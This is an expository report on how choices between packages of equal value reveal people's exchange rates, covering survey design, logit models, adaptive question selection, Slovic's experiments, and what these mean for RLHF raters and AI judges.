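# Eliciting human values and overseer preferences through choices between packages of equal value

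## What a choice between equal-value packages is

A choice between equal-value packages is a way to find out what someone values by offering them two or more options that are worth about the same overall but differ in what they contain, and seeing which one they take. Negotiators use such choices to learn what the other side wants. Economists put them into surveys, and psychologists have used them since the 1970s to study how people decide. AI developers present them whenever they ask a person, or another AI system, which of two similar answers from a model is better. The alternative is to ask directly how much each thing matters. A choice between two equally good packages may show how much of one good a person would give up for another, or it may only show how they break ties.

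### Two jobs

An applicant is choosing between two jobs that differ only in pay and leave. Job A pays $50,000 a year with 10 days of paid leave, and Job B pays $46,000 with 20 days. Pay and leave are *attributes*, features that differ between options and that the chooser may care about. Each job is a *package* of attributes at certain levels. If the applicant would give up at most $400 of pay for each extra day of leave, that is her *exchange rate*. At that rate, B's ten extra days exactly make up for its $4,000 lower pay, so she is *indifferent* between the two jobs. She would prefer B if her rate were $600 a day, and A if it were $200.

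A person's exchange rate between two goods usually changes with how much of each they already have. *Goods and preferences*, part of CORE Econ's economics textbook, gives the example of Karim, who divides his day between work and free time. He finds 15 hours of free time and €540 to spend as good as 16 hours and €446, so he would pay €94 for the extra hour. Once he has 19 hours, he would pay only €32 for another. An *indifference curve* joins all the combinations he finds equally good, and its steepness at any point is his exchange rate there, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution.

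Survey data show the same pattern for paid leave. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, showed 1,815 American workers ten pairs of hypothetical jobs each. Pay varied at random around the worker's actual wage, and two other attributes also differed. They estimated from the workers' choices that, on average, workers would give up 16.4% of their pay to go from no paid leave to 10 days, and 23.0% to go from none to 20. At those rates, $60,000 with no leave, $50,160 with 10 days and $46,200 with 20 days are equally good. The first ten days are worth about $980 each and the next ten about $400 each, so jobs A and B are very nearly equal in value for the average worker in that survey.

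Nobody in the survey named those percentages. Maestas and colleagues assumed that the value of a job to a worker, *V*, is a sum of terms, among them *b* for having the leave and *d* times the logarithm of the wage, with some random noise on top. For noise of the standard kind, the chance of picking B over A is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_B − V_A)).

Fitting this formula to thousands of picks gives *b* and *d*. A worker is indifferent between no leave at wage *w* and leave at wage *w* − *x* when d ln(w) = b + d ln(w − x), so x = w(1 − e^(−b/d)). This *x* is the pay a worker would give up for leave, which is the exchange rate the survey was designed to measure.

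### Ways of asking

The answer to a *direct question* is the value itself, stated as a price ("how much pay would you give up for one more day?"), a rating of each job, a description in words, or an importance weight. In Slovic's *Consistency of Choice Between Equally-Valued Alternatives* (1974), for example, students gave importance weights by dividing 100 points between two attributes.

In *matching*, people fill in a missing number to make two packages equally good. For example, job A pays $50,000 with 10 days of leave, and job B offers 20 days of leave with the salary left blank. An applicant who writes $46,000 has an exchange rate of $400 per day of leave, and one who writes $44,000 has a rate of $600. *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice* (Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to medical projects, asking, for instance,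 how many male patients one project must save to be as attractive as another that saves 100 female patients.

In a *forced choice* the respondent must take A or B and cannot answer "equal" or "undecided". The job survey used forced choices, with four possible answers from "Strongly Prefer Job A" to "Strongly Prefer Job B" and no neutral option. Erlandsson and colleagues point out that someone with no preference can still toss a coin. A forced choice gives less information per question than matching, since it shows only whether the respondent is above or below a certain rate. But a series of them can trace a whole indifference curve if the asker holds one package fixed and varies the other until the respondent switches.

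Researchers define stated and revealed preferences differently. In this report, a *stated preference* is what a chooser claims to value when asked in general terms ("leave matters more to me than pay"), and a *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from choices in particular cases. Maestas and colleagues use "stated preference" for choices between imaginary jobs and "revealed preference" only for jobs that people actually take. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also classes direct comparisons between options as stated preferences. Under this report's wider definition of revealed preference, a choice between imaginary jobs counts as revealed, though it is weaker evidence than a signed contract.

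### Equal to whom?

Jobs A and B can be "equal" in three quite different senses, depending on whose values make them so.

The two contracts may be equal in value to the employer. Suppose each day of leave costs the firm $400 in lost work, so it is content with either contract and can offer both. If the applicant takes B, the employer learns that she values the ten extra days at $4,000 or more; if she takes A, it learns that she values them at $4,000 or less. Negotiation researchers call such offers multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs). Medvec and Galinsky explain in *Putting More on the Table* that the sender first needs a scoring system to compare unlike things, such as compensation, location and vacation days for a job candidate. Harvard's Program on Negotiation, in *How to Use MESOs in Business Negotiations*, advises sending three offers at a time without revealing that the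 sender values them equally.

The applicant may strongly prefer one job even though both cost the employer the same. She would pick job B whether it was worth $10 or $10,000 more to her than job A, so the employer can't tell from her choice how strongly she prefers it. If almost every applicant values leave at well over $400 a day, almost all of them will take B, and the employer will learn little about how they differ. The employer also can't simply try another rate, because two contracts that trade leave for pay at $700 a day would no longer cost it the same.

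A survey designer can build the pair around her best guess about the respondent. If she guesses that a worker with 10 days of leave values a day of leave at $400, she shows jobs A and B, which are equal on her current estimate. Picking B suggests that the worker's rate is higher, so the next pair can test $700. Picking A there would place the rate between $400 and $700. Single picks can be mistakes, so in practice she adjusts her estimate gradually. Designers call this approach utility balance, and it is useful because the asker learns most from questions whose answers she cannot predict. For a related reason, Maestas and colleagues redrew most pairs in which one job was better in every respect, because picks from such pairs add very little information.

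Now suppose the applicant made the jobs equal herself last week, by writing $46,000 in the blank, and today someone asks her to choose between them. The jobs differ by exactly the $400 a day she gave as her rate, so that rate favors neither. In the formula above, V_B − V_A is zero and the chance of either pick is one half. Slovic wrote that most theories of choice of his time predicted this. Frank Restle, one of the theorists he cites, expected people choosing between two vacations of similar total value but very different character to pick each about half the time. On this view, a pick from such a pair should carry no information, and the same applicant asked again a month later should be as likely to switch as not.

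Most of Slovic's respondents consistently chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important. This was an early example of what psychologists now call the prominence effect, in which the more important attribute has more weight when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match the other in value.

A respondent's consistent pick between packages she has matched could have several explanations. She may have misjudged the number when she filled in the blank, in which case the pick corrects it and is evidence about her exchange rate. She may weigh pay and leave differently when matching than when choosing, so that she has no single rate. Or the number may be right, and the pick may come from a *tie-break rule* such as "when in doubt, take the money". An asker who knows that rule can predict how she will settle the next tie, but not what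 she would give up for a day of leave. Slovic favoured the idea that people look for a choice they can easily justify to themselves and others. He acknowledged that his data did not settle whether justifiability influences choices generally or only when nothing else decides the matter.

The survey designer faces the same difficulty. As her estimate improves, her pairs get closer to the respondent's point of indifference, and a tie-break rule can more easily decide the choice.

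Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and doubt that a rate always exists. They describe two candidates for a university post, one with a stronger research record and the other with better teaching scores. If research and teaching are separate kinds of value with no common scale, a lead in one cannot outweigh a lead in the other, and the selectors can only decide which kind to go by. Walasek and Brown intend this to apply to everyday choices, including those between jobs that differ in pay, location and hours. On that view, the applicant's $46,000 may reflect little more than the fact that someone asked for a number.

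Their argument is indirect, as they admit. It rests on how many odd findings about choice become less odd without a common scale. In the job survey, the share of workers accepting a job tended to rise with its relative pay, which looks more like trading off pay against conditions than always going by one or the other. But workers with different cut-offs, such as refusing any pay cut over 10%, could produce the same trend, so the survey does not show whether any one worker was trading off.

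### Who does the choosing

Most of the research studies people choosing for themselves, such as workers, shoppers, students and negotiators. In AI development the respondent is often an *overseer*, meaning the person or AI system whose judgement another AI system is trained or checked against. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers show a person two answers from a model and ask which is better. They fit a reward function, a formula that scores answers, to many such picks, and then train the model to produce answers that score highly. Each answer is also a package, since one may be more accurate but curt and the other friendlier but vague. The rater's picks are supposed to show how much friendliness makes up for a given amount of vagueness.

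The fitting usually relies on an assumption that Tan and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality. The probability of a choice *c* is proportional to exp(β E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is its expected utility and β sets how reliably the chooser takes the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity the chooser always takes the better option. With two options whose values are certain and β set to 1, this is the formula from the job survey. It assumes that a rater who finds two answers equally good will choose each half the time. Suppose she always breaks such ties in favour of the longer answer. The fitted reward function will then assign value to length, and the developers will train a model to write longer answers even though she chose them only out of habit.

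Tan and colleagues object more broadly that people depart from this model systematically, not just randomly. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann, who found that observers cannot always distinguish between rival accounts that fit the same behaviour, even by favouring the simpler one. One such account is that people choose against their own preferences.

An *AI judge* is an AI system that acts as overseer by comparing or grading the outputs of AI systems. Researchers can give it the same kinds of pairs and work out exchange rates from its choices in the same way. Saying that an AI judge "values" something need only mean that its choices follow a regular pattern.

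### Accuracy and robustness

Choices and direct questions can be compared on two tests. One is *accuracy*, which means getting the values right. A researcher can fix the weights in advance, for instance by paying participants $4 for every day of leave they secure in a mock negotiation, and check whether a method recovers that figure. Or she can check whether the answers predict choices that have consequences. Maestas and colleagues looked up their respondents' working conditions three years later to see whether people who had valued an attribute highly tended to stay in jobs that had it.

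*Robustness* means getting the same answer when the wording, the order of the options, the day, or the response format changes, since none of these should matter. It is easier to check than accuracy because nobody has to know the right answer, but a robust answer can still be wrong. For example, an applicant who settles every tie by taking the money will give the same answer in any order and on any day, but an asker who reads her picks as a rate below $400 will be wrong every time.

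The format of a question is known to affect the values people report, even when the question is direct. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports experiments in which people favoured the option better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or judged how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or put a money value on them. Ratings fell in between. Feld, Nagy and Osman (2020), in *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, found the same problem among job seekers in Egypt. They randomly assigned people to different methods of asking what job amenities were worth, also gave everyone a set of choice questions, and got substantially different values across methods. They concluded that researchers should check such estimates against people's actual choices.

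## Why near-equal questions are informative, and when they stop being so

Suppose an hour saved on a journey is worth somewhere between $0 and $40 to a commuter, and the asker has no idea where in that range. The asker offers her two trains, one of which is an hour faster and costs $20 more. If she never makes mistakes, her choice shows whether the hour is worth more or less than $20 to her, which halves the range. If she takes the fast train, the midpoint of the remaining range is $30, so the next fast train costs $30 more than the slow one. The one after that costs $25 or $35 more, depending on her answer. After five answers, the range is $1.25 wide.

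Questions away from the midpoint narrow the range less on average. If the fast train had cost $36 extra at the start, she would probably have refused it, and the asker would have learned only that her hour is worth less than $36. On average, that question leaves a range $32.80 wide, while the $20 question at the midpoint leaves one $20 wide. Information theorists measure what an answer teaches in *bits*. A yes-or-no answer gives one bit when both answers were equally likely, so the $20 question yields one bit, while the $36 question yields an average of 0.47 bits.

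A commuter who knew the value of her hour to the nearest $1.25 could state it in answer to one direct question, but survey designers tend to doubt that people can do this. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that policy-makers can choose between two housing policies but find it very hard to spell out everything they value. They add that people make fewer errors when asked to pick an option than when asked how strongly they prefer it.

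The trains in the midpoint question are equal in value only by the asker's estimate. If an hour is really worth $35 to the commuter, a $20 fast train is an obvious bargain, and she has to think only when the price gets close to $35. She can therefore answer the early questions easily, even though the asker can't easily predict her answers. The questions become less informative when the trains are nearly equal in value to her as well.

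### Adding noise

Real commuters make mistakes, and the usual way to allow for them is the formula from the job survey, which economists call the *logit model*. For choices between two packages, it is the same as the *Bradley-Terry model*. If *w* is the list of weights the commuter puts on the attributes, and *d* is the list of differences between the packages on each attribute (B minus A), then the difference in value is w·d, the sum of each difference times its weight. The chance that she takes B is p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·d)).

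Suppose a commuter values an hour at $22 and picks the better train 90% of the time when it is better by $10. In the opening question, the fast train is better for her by only $2, so the formula gives a 61% chance that she takes it and a 39% chance that she answers wrong. After a wrong answer, an asker who halves the range would discard the half that contains the true value. When answers are noisy, the asker therefore has to shift probability across the range instead of deleting parts of it.

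How much does one noisy answer tell? Let y be 1 if she takes B and 0 if she takes A. The logarithm of the probability of her answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to the weights is (y − p)d. A steep slope means that the answer fits some weights much better than others. The standard measure, Fisher information, is the average square of this slope. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information in one answer is

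I = p(1 − p) d dᵀ.

Here d dᵀ is the outer product of d with itself, a table whose entry in row i and column j is d_i times d_j. The asker adds these tables over the questions, and the larger the total, the more precisely the answers determine the weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. With the same d, the asker would learn about as much from 25 answers that were 99% predictable as from one that was a toss-up.

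The size of the differences between the two options matters as much as the balance. Two identical trains are perfectly balanced, but every entry of d is zero, so we learn nothing from the choice. A good pair is therefore equal in total value but very different in make-up. If two pairs are equally balanced and one has differences twice as large, that pair provides four times as much information.

Exactly balanced pairs can identify the exchange rate between time and money, but not how strong the preferences are relative to the noise. In such a pair w·d is zero, and it stays zero if all the weights double, so someone who cares intensely about both time and money and hardly ever errs splits evenly, just like someone who barely cares about either. The information about overall strength is p(1 − p)(w·d)², which is zero at p = 0.5 and peaks at about p = 0.92. Measuring how reliable someone is therefore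 requires some fairly easy questions.

Errors are expensive. If a respondent gives the wrong answer with probability e, a yes-or-no question that would have been worth one bit is worth

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. An error rate of 10% brings this down to about 0.53, and 20% brings it to 0.28. Narrowing $40 to $1.25 takes five bits, so at a 10% error rate the asker needs at least nine or ten answers on average instead of five.

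### Bigger trades

The asker can reduce errors without changing the rate on offer by making the trade larger. Suppose the commuter whose hour is worth $22 is still offered time at $20 an hour, but the faster journey now saves five hours and costs $100 more. The fast option is better for her by $10, and she takes it 90% of the time instead of 61%. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but the squared difference in hours rises from 1 to 25, so her answer gives more than nine times as much information about what an hour is worth to her. The information keeps increasing until the difference reaches about five and a half hours, where she answers correctly some 92% of the time, and then falls because her answer becomes too predictable.

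The calculation assumes that her exchange rate and the size of the noise stay the same whatever the size of the trade. Either assumption may fail. Karim, in the textbook example, would pay much less for an hour of free time once he had plenty, and people may be less precise when comparing larger sums.

Bigger trades also help with tie-breaks. Suppose our commuter favours the cheaper train as if it came with a $3 bonus, whatever the length of the trip. With one-hour differences she will switch trains at $19 an hour, and the asker will underestimate her rate by $3 an hour. With five-hour differences she will switch at $21.40. If instead she gives money more weight when she chooses than when she matches, as in the prominence effect, she will switch at the same lower rate whatever the size of the trade. An asker who varies the size can in principle tell a tie-break rule from a different weighting,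 as long as the commuter's exchange rate stays constant.

### Balancing questions in advance

To choose a good question, the asker needs to know p, but p depends on the weights the asker is trying to find out. For a long time, survey designers got around this circularity by assuming that all the weights were zero. Under that assumption, everyone is indifferent between all packages, so every p is one half and the designer only has to arrange the differences between packages well.

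Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The importance of utility balance in efficient choice designs*, proposed starting from a reasonable guess at the weights instead. The designer uses that guess to estimate each package's value, then changes the packages until the options in each question are closer in value. One way to do this is to swap levels between options. If job A has both the higher pay and the longer leave, giving the longer leave to job B means respondents have to trade pay against leave. The other way they describe is to relabel an attribute's levels, for example by swapping "10 days" and "20 days" throughout the survey. This changes which levels appear together but keeps the survey's overall structure.

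Utility balance competes with three other aims. Designers also want attributes to vary independently of one another (orthogonality), each level to appear equally often (level balance), and the options in a question to share as few levels as possible (minimal overlap), which is the same as wanting a large d. Huber and Zwerina treated choosing a design as a trade-off among all four aims.

Across five designs, the procedure cut the number of respondents needed for a given precision by 10 to 50%. The reduction was smaller when the guess at the weights was badly wrong, but still substantial. In one example, 11 of 15 pairs were balanced, compared with none in the orthogonal design, and efficiency improved by 33%. By the argument above, the designers were right to leave the other four pairs unbalanced, because a survey of only perfectly balanced pairs could not measure the strength of anyone's preferences.

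### Cutting down the possible weights

A designer who writes all the questions beforehand has to use the same guess about preferences for everyone. An adaptive survey revises its guess after each answer, as the train questions did. With more than two attributes, revising the guess becomes a geometry problem.

If three attributes have positive weights that sum to one, the possible sets of weights form a triangle. Each question corresponds to a straight line across the triangle, with people who would pick A on one side and people who would pick B on the other. Anyone whose weights lie on the line is indifferent. The person's answer rules out the weights on one side. With more attributes, the triangle becomes a polyhedron and the line becomes a plane.

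In 2004, Toubia, Hauser and Simester published the best-known way of choosing these cuts. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Find a central point of the remaining polyhedron and fit an ellipsoid around the polyhedron.
2. Find the longest axis of the ellipsoid, which is the direction in which the asker knows least.
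3. Construct two packages whose dividing plane passes through the centre and is roughly perpendicular to that axis. Neither package may be better on every attribute.
4. Put the question, discard the side that the answer rules out, and start again.

Cutting through the centre makes the two answers about equally likely, and cutting across the longest axis keeps the remaining region from becoming long and thin.

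The method assumes that people never answer wrongly, so a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. Later researchers relaxed this assumption. Toubia and colleagues assigned probabilities to several regions at once, and Bertsimas and O'Hair allowed for a limited number of wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues raise a different objection, that nobody had proved the polyhedron must shrink to a point, since successive cuts can be nearly parallel and keep trimming the same direction. Their coordinate-wise method reverses the earlier order by choosing the cuts before the packages. The asker finds the smallest ball that encloses the remaining polyhedron and lays mutually perpendicular cuts through the ball's centre, one for each dimension. The asker then solves a system of linear equations to find packages that produce those cuts. They prove that the width of the region falls by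 at least a fixed proportion with each round of questions. In their numerical experiments with several attributes, the new method converged about as fast as the old one, so its advantage there is mainly the guarantee. The method still assumes error-free answers.

The same idea works for attitudes to risk, where the asker has to find a whole utility curve. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) offer people a choice between a sure amount and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome is $0, with a utility of 0, and the best is $1,000, with a utility of 1, the gamble's expected utility equals the probability of winning. The asker picks the sure amount whose utility is least certain, then sets the probability of winning halfway between the lowest and highest utilities that amount could have.

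For instance, suppose the asker knows that a person is averse to risk and that her utility curve is nowhere more than twice as steep as a straight line from $0 to $1,000. The uncertainty is then greatest at $500, whose utility could be anything from 0.5 to 1. The asker offers her a choice between $500 for sure and a 75% chance of $1,000. If she takes the $500, its utility is at least 0.75, which halves the range. The asker then looks for the amount whose utility is now most uncertain. An older method, the random utility split, picks the sure amount at random instead.

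Chen and colleagues prove that their sequence of questions converges to the true curve if the person obeys expected utility theory and her preferences do not change. In their simulations, it converged much faster than the random method and a polyhedral method.

### Why easy questions can beat balanced ones

Researchers in robotics ran into the problem of identical options. They wanted robots to learn how people would like them to move, and did it by showing a person two movements and asking which was better. A popular rule for choosing the pair, *volume removal*, favours the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. For two options its score is

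1 − P² − (1 − P)²,

where P is the probability, on the robot's current estimates, that the person picks the first one. The highest possible score is one half, at P = 0.5. But if the two movements are identical P is always 0.5, so a pair that can teach the robot nothing gets a perfect score.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved this in *Asking Easy Questions*. They concluded that volume removal had worked well in practice only because the computer search failed to find the question that scored highest on its measure and settled on lower-scoring ones.

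Even when the options differ, the rule can produce questions that few people can answer. In the paper's example, a robot is learning how fast a user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether they prefer 4.9 or 5.1. The answer would halve the range, but hardly anyone could tell the two speeds apart. A choice between 3 and 7 would split the range at the same point, and most people would find it easy.

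The alternative is to choose questions by *expected information*:

1. Keep a probability for every candidate set of weights.
2. For each possible question, work out how uncertain the asker is about the answer.
3. For each candidate set of weights, work out how uncertain a person with those weights would be about her own answer, and take the average.
4. Subtract the average from the asker's uncertainty, and ask the question with the largest difference.
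5. Update the probabilities with the answer and repeat.

The expected information from an answer is the asker's uncertainty about it minus the respondent's own uncertainty. If a pair is a toss-up for everyone, both have one bit of uncertainty, so the answer provides no information. If half the candidate weights clearly favour one option and half clearly favour the other, the asker still has one bit of uncertainty but the respondent has almost none, so the answer provides nearly a full bit. If she errs 10% of the time, it provides the 0.53 bits calculated above. The second pair is more informative because the respondent is less uncertain, not because the calculation adds a bonus for easy questions.

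Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in simulations of four tasks, with 100 users for each. Choosing questions by expected information recovered the weights faster in all four tasks and produced fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The simulated users' errors followed the logit formula, so these results assume the formula is right and don't test it.

They also tried both rules on people, 15 in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question. In every task, people rated the questions chosen by expected information as easier. In the driving and throwing tasks, they were also less likely to find the two options indistinguishable when expected information had chosen the question. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one movement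 based on each set of learned weights and on the whole preferred the one learned from the expected-information questions. This last result is the most important, but it comes from only 15 people, who had first ranked the features to make their answers more consistent.

The 2019 paper also claimed that picking the best question one at a time was guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) retracts that claim because the mathematical property behind it does not hold once each question depends on earlier answers. The use of expected information is therefore supported by its logic and by experiments. Expected information also provides a natural stopping point. If the asker sets the minimum information that would justify each question, the survey should end when no remaining question is expected to meet its minimum.

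### How balance can bias the answers

So far the respondent has only picked an option. Many surveys also ask how strongly she prefers it, and Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, found that balancing the options' values does harm in such questions. They examined Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a market-research program that had been widely used for more than 25 years. The program uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose two products as close as possible in value to her, then asks her to rate how strongly she prefers one.

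In one simulation, 1,000 people all placed the same values on ten features of a laptop bag and answered with random errors that averaged zero. The estimated weights were still too high on average, and by a larger percentage for small weights. A true weight of 10 was estimated at 11.8 (18% too high) and a true weight of 100 at 111.6 (about 12% too high). Price had one of the smaller weights, so the survey overstated how much people cared about money and understated what they would pay for the best features. The most valued feature was worth $150 but the survey estimate was $142, so a firm that could add it for $145 would have wrongly left it out.

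Hauser and Toubia trace the bias to a *winner's curse*, a term from auction theory. The highest bidder for an oil field tends to have overestimated how much oil is in it. Similarly, when a pair looks perfectly balanced, earlier errors tend to have hidden an imbalance. The respondent's rating is then more lopsided on average than the program predicted, and the correction pushes the weights up. When they kept the same questions but generated new errors, the bias disappeared. Asking more questions did not help, since the bias grew over roughly the first 20.

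Balance also made the estimates less precise, by about 26.5% in the simulations. This is because, when people give ratings with a constant amount of noise, each answer contributes d dᵀ to the information without the factor p(1 − p). The asker therefore gains nothing by making p close to one half, but still loses information about how large the weights are. If every pair is perfectly balanced, the ratings should all be zero whether the weights are large or small, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

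Pooling answers across people introduced a second, downward bias. The program tends to ask a follow-up question about whichever feature a person seems to value less, so each feature's data come disproportionately from people who don't care for it. In a simulation where people's tastes varied, the pooled weights came out 41% too low. Hauser and Toubia warn against hoping that the two biases cancel.

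Neither problem has to arise when people only pick the option they prefer. Hauser and Toubia tested adaptive polyhedral pick-one questions and found that they were slightly more efficient than a fixed orthogonal survey, with no significant difference in bias. They recommend pick-one questions to anyone who wants to give respondents hard choices. They also prove that the best pick-one questions are closer to balanced when people answer more reliably, so careful respondents should get more closely matched pairs than careless ones.

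Pick-one questions are also limited when a survey asks each person very few of them, as often happens when AI developers collect comparisons from many raters. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one comparison per person is enough to recover a population's average weights, but not to show how far people differ from that average, however many people take part. Two comparisons per person can show this if the asker tracks which answers came from the same person. A single comparison with a graded answer, such as "strongly" or "slightly", would also be enough.

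### Do people really make more mistakes on close pairs?

Under the logit formula, people make more errors as two options get closer in value. This assumption is hard to check directly because an error is a choice that goes against someone's true weights, and nobody can observe those weights.

Hauser and Toubia found indirect evidence of more response error in a real survey about laptop bags, in which 80 people answered balanced questions and 88 answered fixed ones. Hauser and Toubia estimated that the random error in the ratings was 16% larger for the balanced questions. The robot users' trouble telling options apart also suggests that close options lead to more errors. However, Hauser and Toubia cite work by Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel suggesting that people spend longer on pick-one questions when the options are close, and make fewer errors as a result. Other market researchers have suggested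 that hard pairs hold people's interest.

These findings are compatible. Near-equal options may make people try harder when they have to pick one, but may bring little benefit when people only have to mark a scale. Extra effort cannot help much once the options are as close as 4.9 and 5.1.

### A test with 193 people

Most of the evidence for adaptive questions comes from simulations, in which the researcher chooses the true weights and can check the answer against them. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) tested one method on people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*. They asked online workers to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and having to decide which COVID-19 patients should get intensive-care beds.

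Participants chose between policies. Johnston and colleagues generated 25 rules that ranked patients by age and waiting time, and simulated what each would have done in the United Kingdom between April and July 2020. Participants saw how many life-years each policy saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of survival and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. The packages involved trade-offs, since a policy that saved more life-years might give older patients less chance of a bed.

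Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the method of Vayanos and colleagues and ten chosen at random. Half the participants had the random questions first, and everyone did three short puzzles between the two sets to clear their minds. The method chooses questions for the recommendations they lead to, rather than for balance as such. For every possible question, it works out which policy it would recommend after each possible answer, and rates that policy by its value under the least favourable weights still consistent with the person's answers. It then asks the question whose least helpful answer leads to the highest-rated recommendation. Unlike the basic polyhedral methods, it also allows for some inconsistency in the person's answers.

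Each set of ten answers led to a recommended policy, and the last question asked the participant to choose between the two recommendations. Of the 193 people left after checks for careless answering, 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. The other 155 favoured the policy from the adaptive questions by 94 to 61, which Johnston and colleagues describe as a 21% advantage. If people had chosen at random, a gap that large would have come up less than 1% of the time.

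Among participants with a preference, 61% favoured the policy from the carefully chosen questions over the one from the random questions. This is decent evidence that choosing questions carefully helps, though the advantage is moderate. Each participant compared both methods, so differences between groups can't explain the result. The participants were mostly young and white, and only half worked in healthcare. On average, they took six and a half minutes to complete the whole questionnaire, which included 21 comparisons of policies with 14 visible features each.

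The experiment compared adaptive questions with random ones, so it can't show whether balanced questions work better than easy ones, or whether either works better than asking people directly how much they care about life-years or fairness between age groups. The final test was another choice between two policies in the same format. Someone who coped with 14 numbers by looking only at life-years saved would have done the same in the final test, and predicting that shortcut would have counted as a success for the adaptive method.

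## Experiments in which people choose between options they had matched

A survey designer who guesses at someone's values to make two options equal can't be sure how close to equal they are for that person. Slovic avoided guessing by having people match two options in value themselves and later choose between them.

### Slovic's four experiments

Slovic reported the experiments in 1974 and published them as an article the next year. In the first, 41 male students at the University of Michigan compared two baseball players, one with the higher batting average and the other with more home runs. One of the four figures was missing, and each student wrote in the value that would make the players equally valuable to their teams. They did the same for two teams, one with the better record against the first-place team in the league and the other with the better record against the last-place team.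 Three weeks later they ranked four players and four teams, including the matched pairs, and they did so again a week after that. Slovic surrounded these questions with unrelated tasks to make the students unlikely to remember their earlier answers.

He expected the students to choose by batting average, which 12 of 14 people in a pilot survey had considered more important than home runs. Both times, 22 students ranked the player with the better batting average higher and 6 ranked the home-run hitter higher, while 13 switched. If they had chosen at random, about 10 would have favoured each player twice and about 20 would have switched. The results for the teams were more lopsided. Both times, 26 students favoured the team that did better against the leaders and 5 favoured the other, while 10 switched.

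Slovic had decided for these students which attribute was more important, but in the second experiment he asked the participants. At the University of Oregon, 101 students matched ten pairs of options, including college applicants, car tyres, routes to work, and gift packages of cash and coupons. After an unrelated task, they chose one option from each pair. A week later, they divided 100 points between the two attributes of each pair to show how much each mattered, then chose again.

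Across the ten pairs, 78% of the first choices went to the option that was better on the student's own more important attribute. The share was lowest, at 64%, for two athletes who differed in how many chin-ups and sit-ups they could do, and highest, at 88%, for the gifts. On average, students gave 58 of the 100 points to the more important attribute of the athletes and 73 to that of the gifts. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between these points and the share of choices was 0.52, a moderate positive relationship. The more important attribute of the tyres also received an average of 58 points, but 79% of choices went to the tyre that was better on it.

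Students chose the same option a week later 80% of the time. If each choice had been an independent draw with the odds Slovic observed for that pair, about 66% of the answers would have agreed. The group's general lean therefore explains much of the consistency, but individual students must also have had steady inclinations of their own. One weakness is that the students gave their importance weights a week after first choosing, so some may have given more points to an attribute because they remembered choosing by it. Such memories can't explain the baseball rankings in the first experiment, because Slovic had named the more important attribute in advance.

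Two decision researchers, MacCrimmon and Siu, had criticised fill-in-the-blank matching because the questions are hard and people have little reason to think about them carefully. Slovic therefore used a more laborious method in his third experiment. He trained 14 student smokers to draw indifference curves for bundles of money and cigarettes. Each student started from a reference bundle, worked out which other bundles he would accept in its place and which he would refuse, and narrowed the gap until he could draw the boundary between the two. The four reference bundles were $2.40, $4.00, nine packs of cigarettes and 19 packs. Slovic based part of each student's pay, in money or cigarettes, on the curves the student had drawn.

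Two or three days later, each student chose one bundle from each pair in a set. Usually 24 of the pairs came from his own curves, and these were mixed with 24 other pairs. He knew he would receive his choice from one pair picked at random. Slovic excluded five students whose curves depended heavily on whether the reference bundle was money or cigarettes. Of the other nine, five took the bundle with more money in 75% to 96% of the pairs. One usually took the bundle with more cigarettes. Another favoured the bundle with the second-largest sum of money on each curve, and took the one with more money whenever that bundle was not on offer. The last two had no clear preference, and one of them said afterwards that he had chosen at random.

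Five of nine students, or five of 14 if we count those excluded, is modest support for the idea that people choose according to the more important attribute. The experiment is more useful for showing that the pattern persisted despite careful matching and real payment, and that people differ in how they settle ties.

Participants in the fourth experiment did no matching. Slovic asked 11 staff members at his research institute to imagine hiring one of two typists. Typist A was faster and typist B produced neater work, and he told them to assume that B's advantage in quality exactly offset A's advantage in speed. Ten of the 11 chose B. If each had chosen by flipping a fair coin, at least 10 would have chosen B less than 1% of the time.

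Some of their explanations suggested that they hadn't accepted the equality, so Slovic interviewed six more employees and challenged any attempt to deny it. One refused to choose and suggested tossing a coin. The other five chose B. In the interview that Slovic printed, the typist first suggested that B must be more intelligent, and the interviewer asked her to assume that the job was mainly typing. She then suggested that B would bring more imagination to the job. The interviewer told her that she was broadening B's advantage and asked her to treat A and B as equal. She ended by explaining that readers see how a page looks but not how long it took. She said she would not toss a coin, especially when dealing with human beings.

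Declaring two options equal removes any error in a matched number, but her answers show that a person who privately still thinks B is better can choose B for that reason rather than to break a tie.

### Testing people away from the tie

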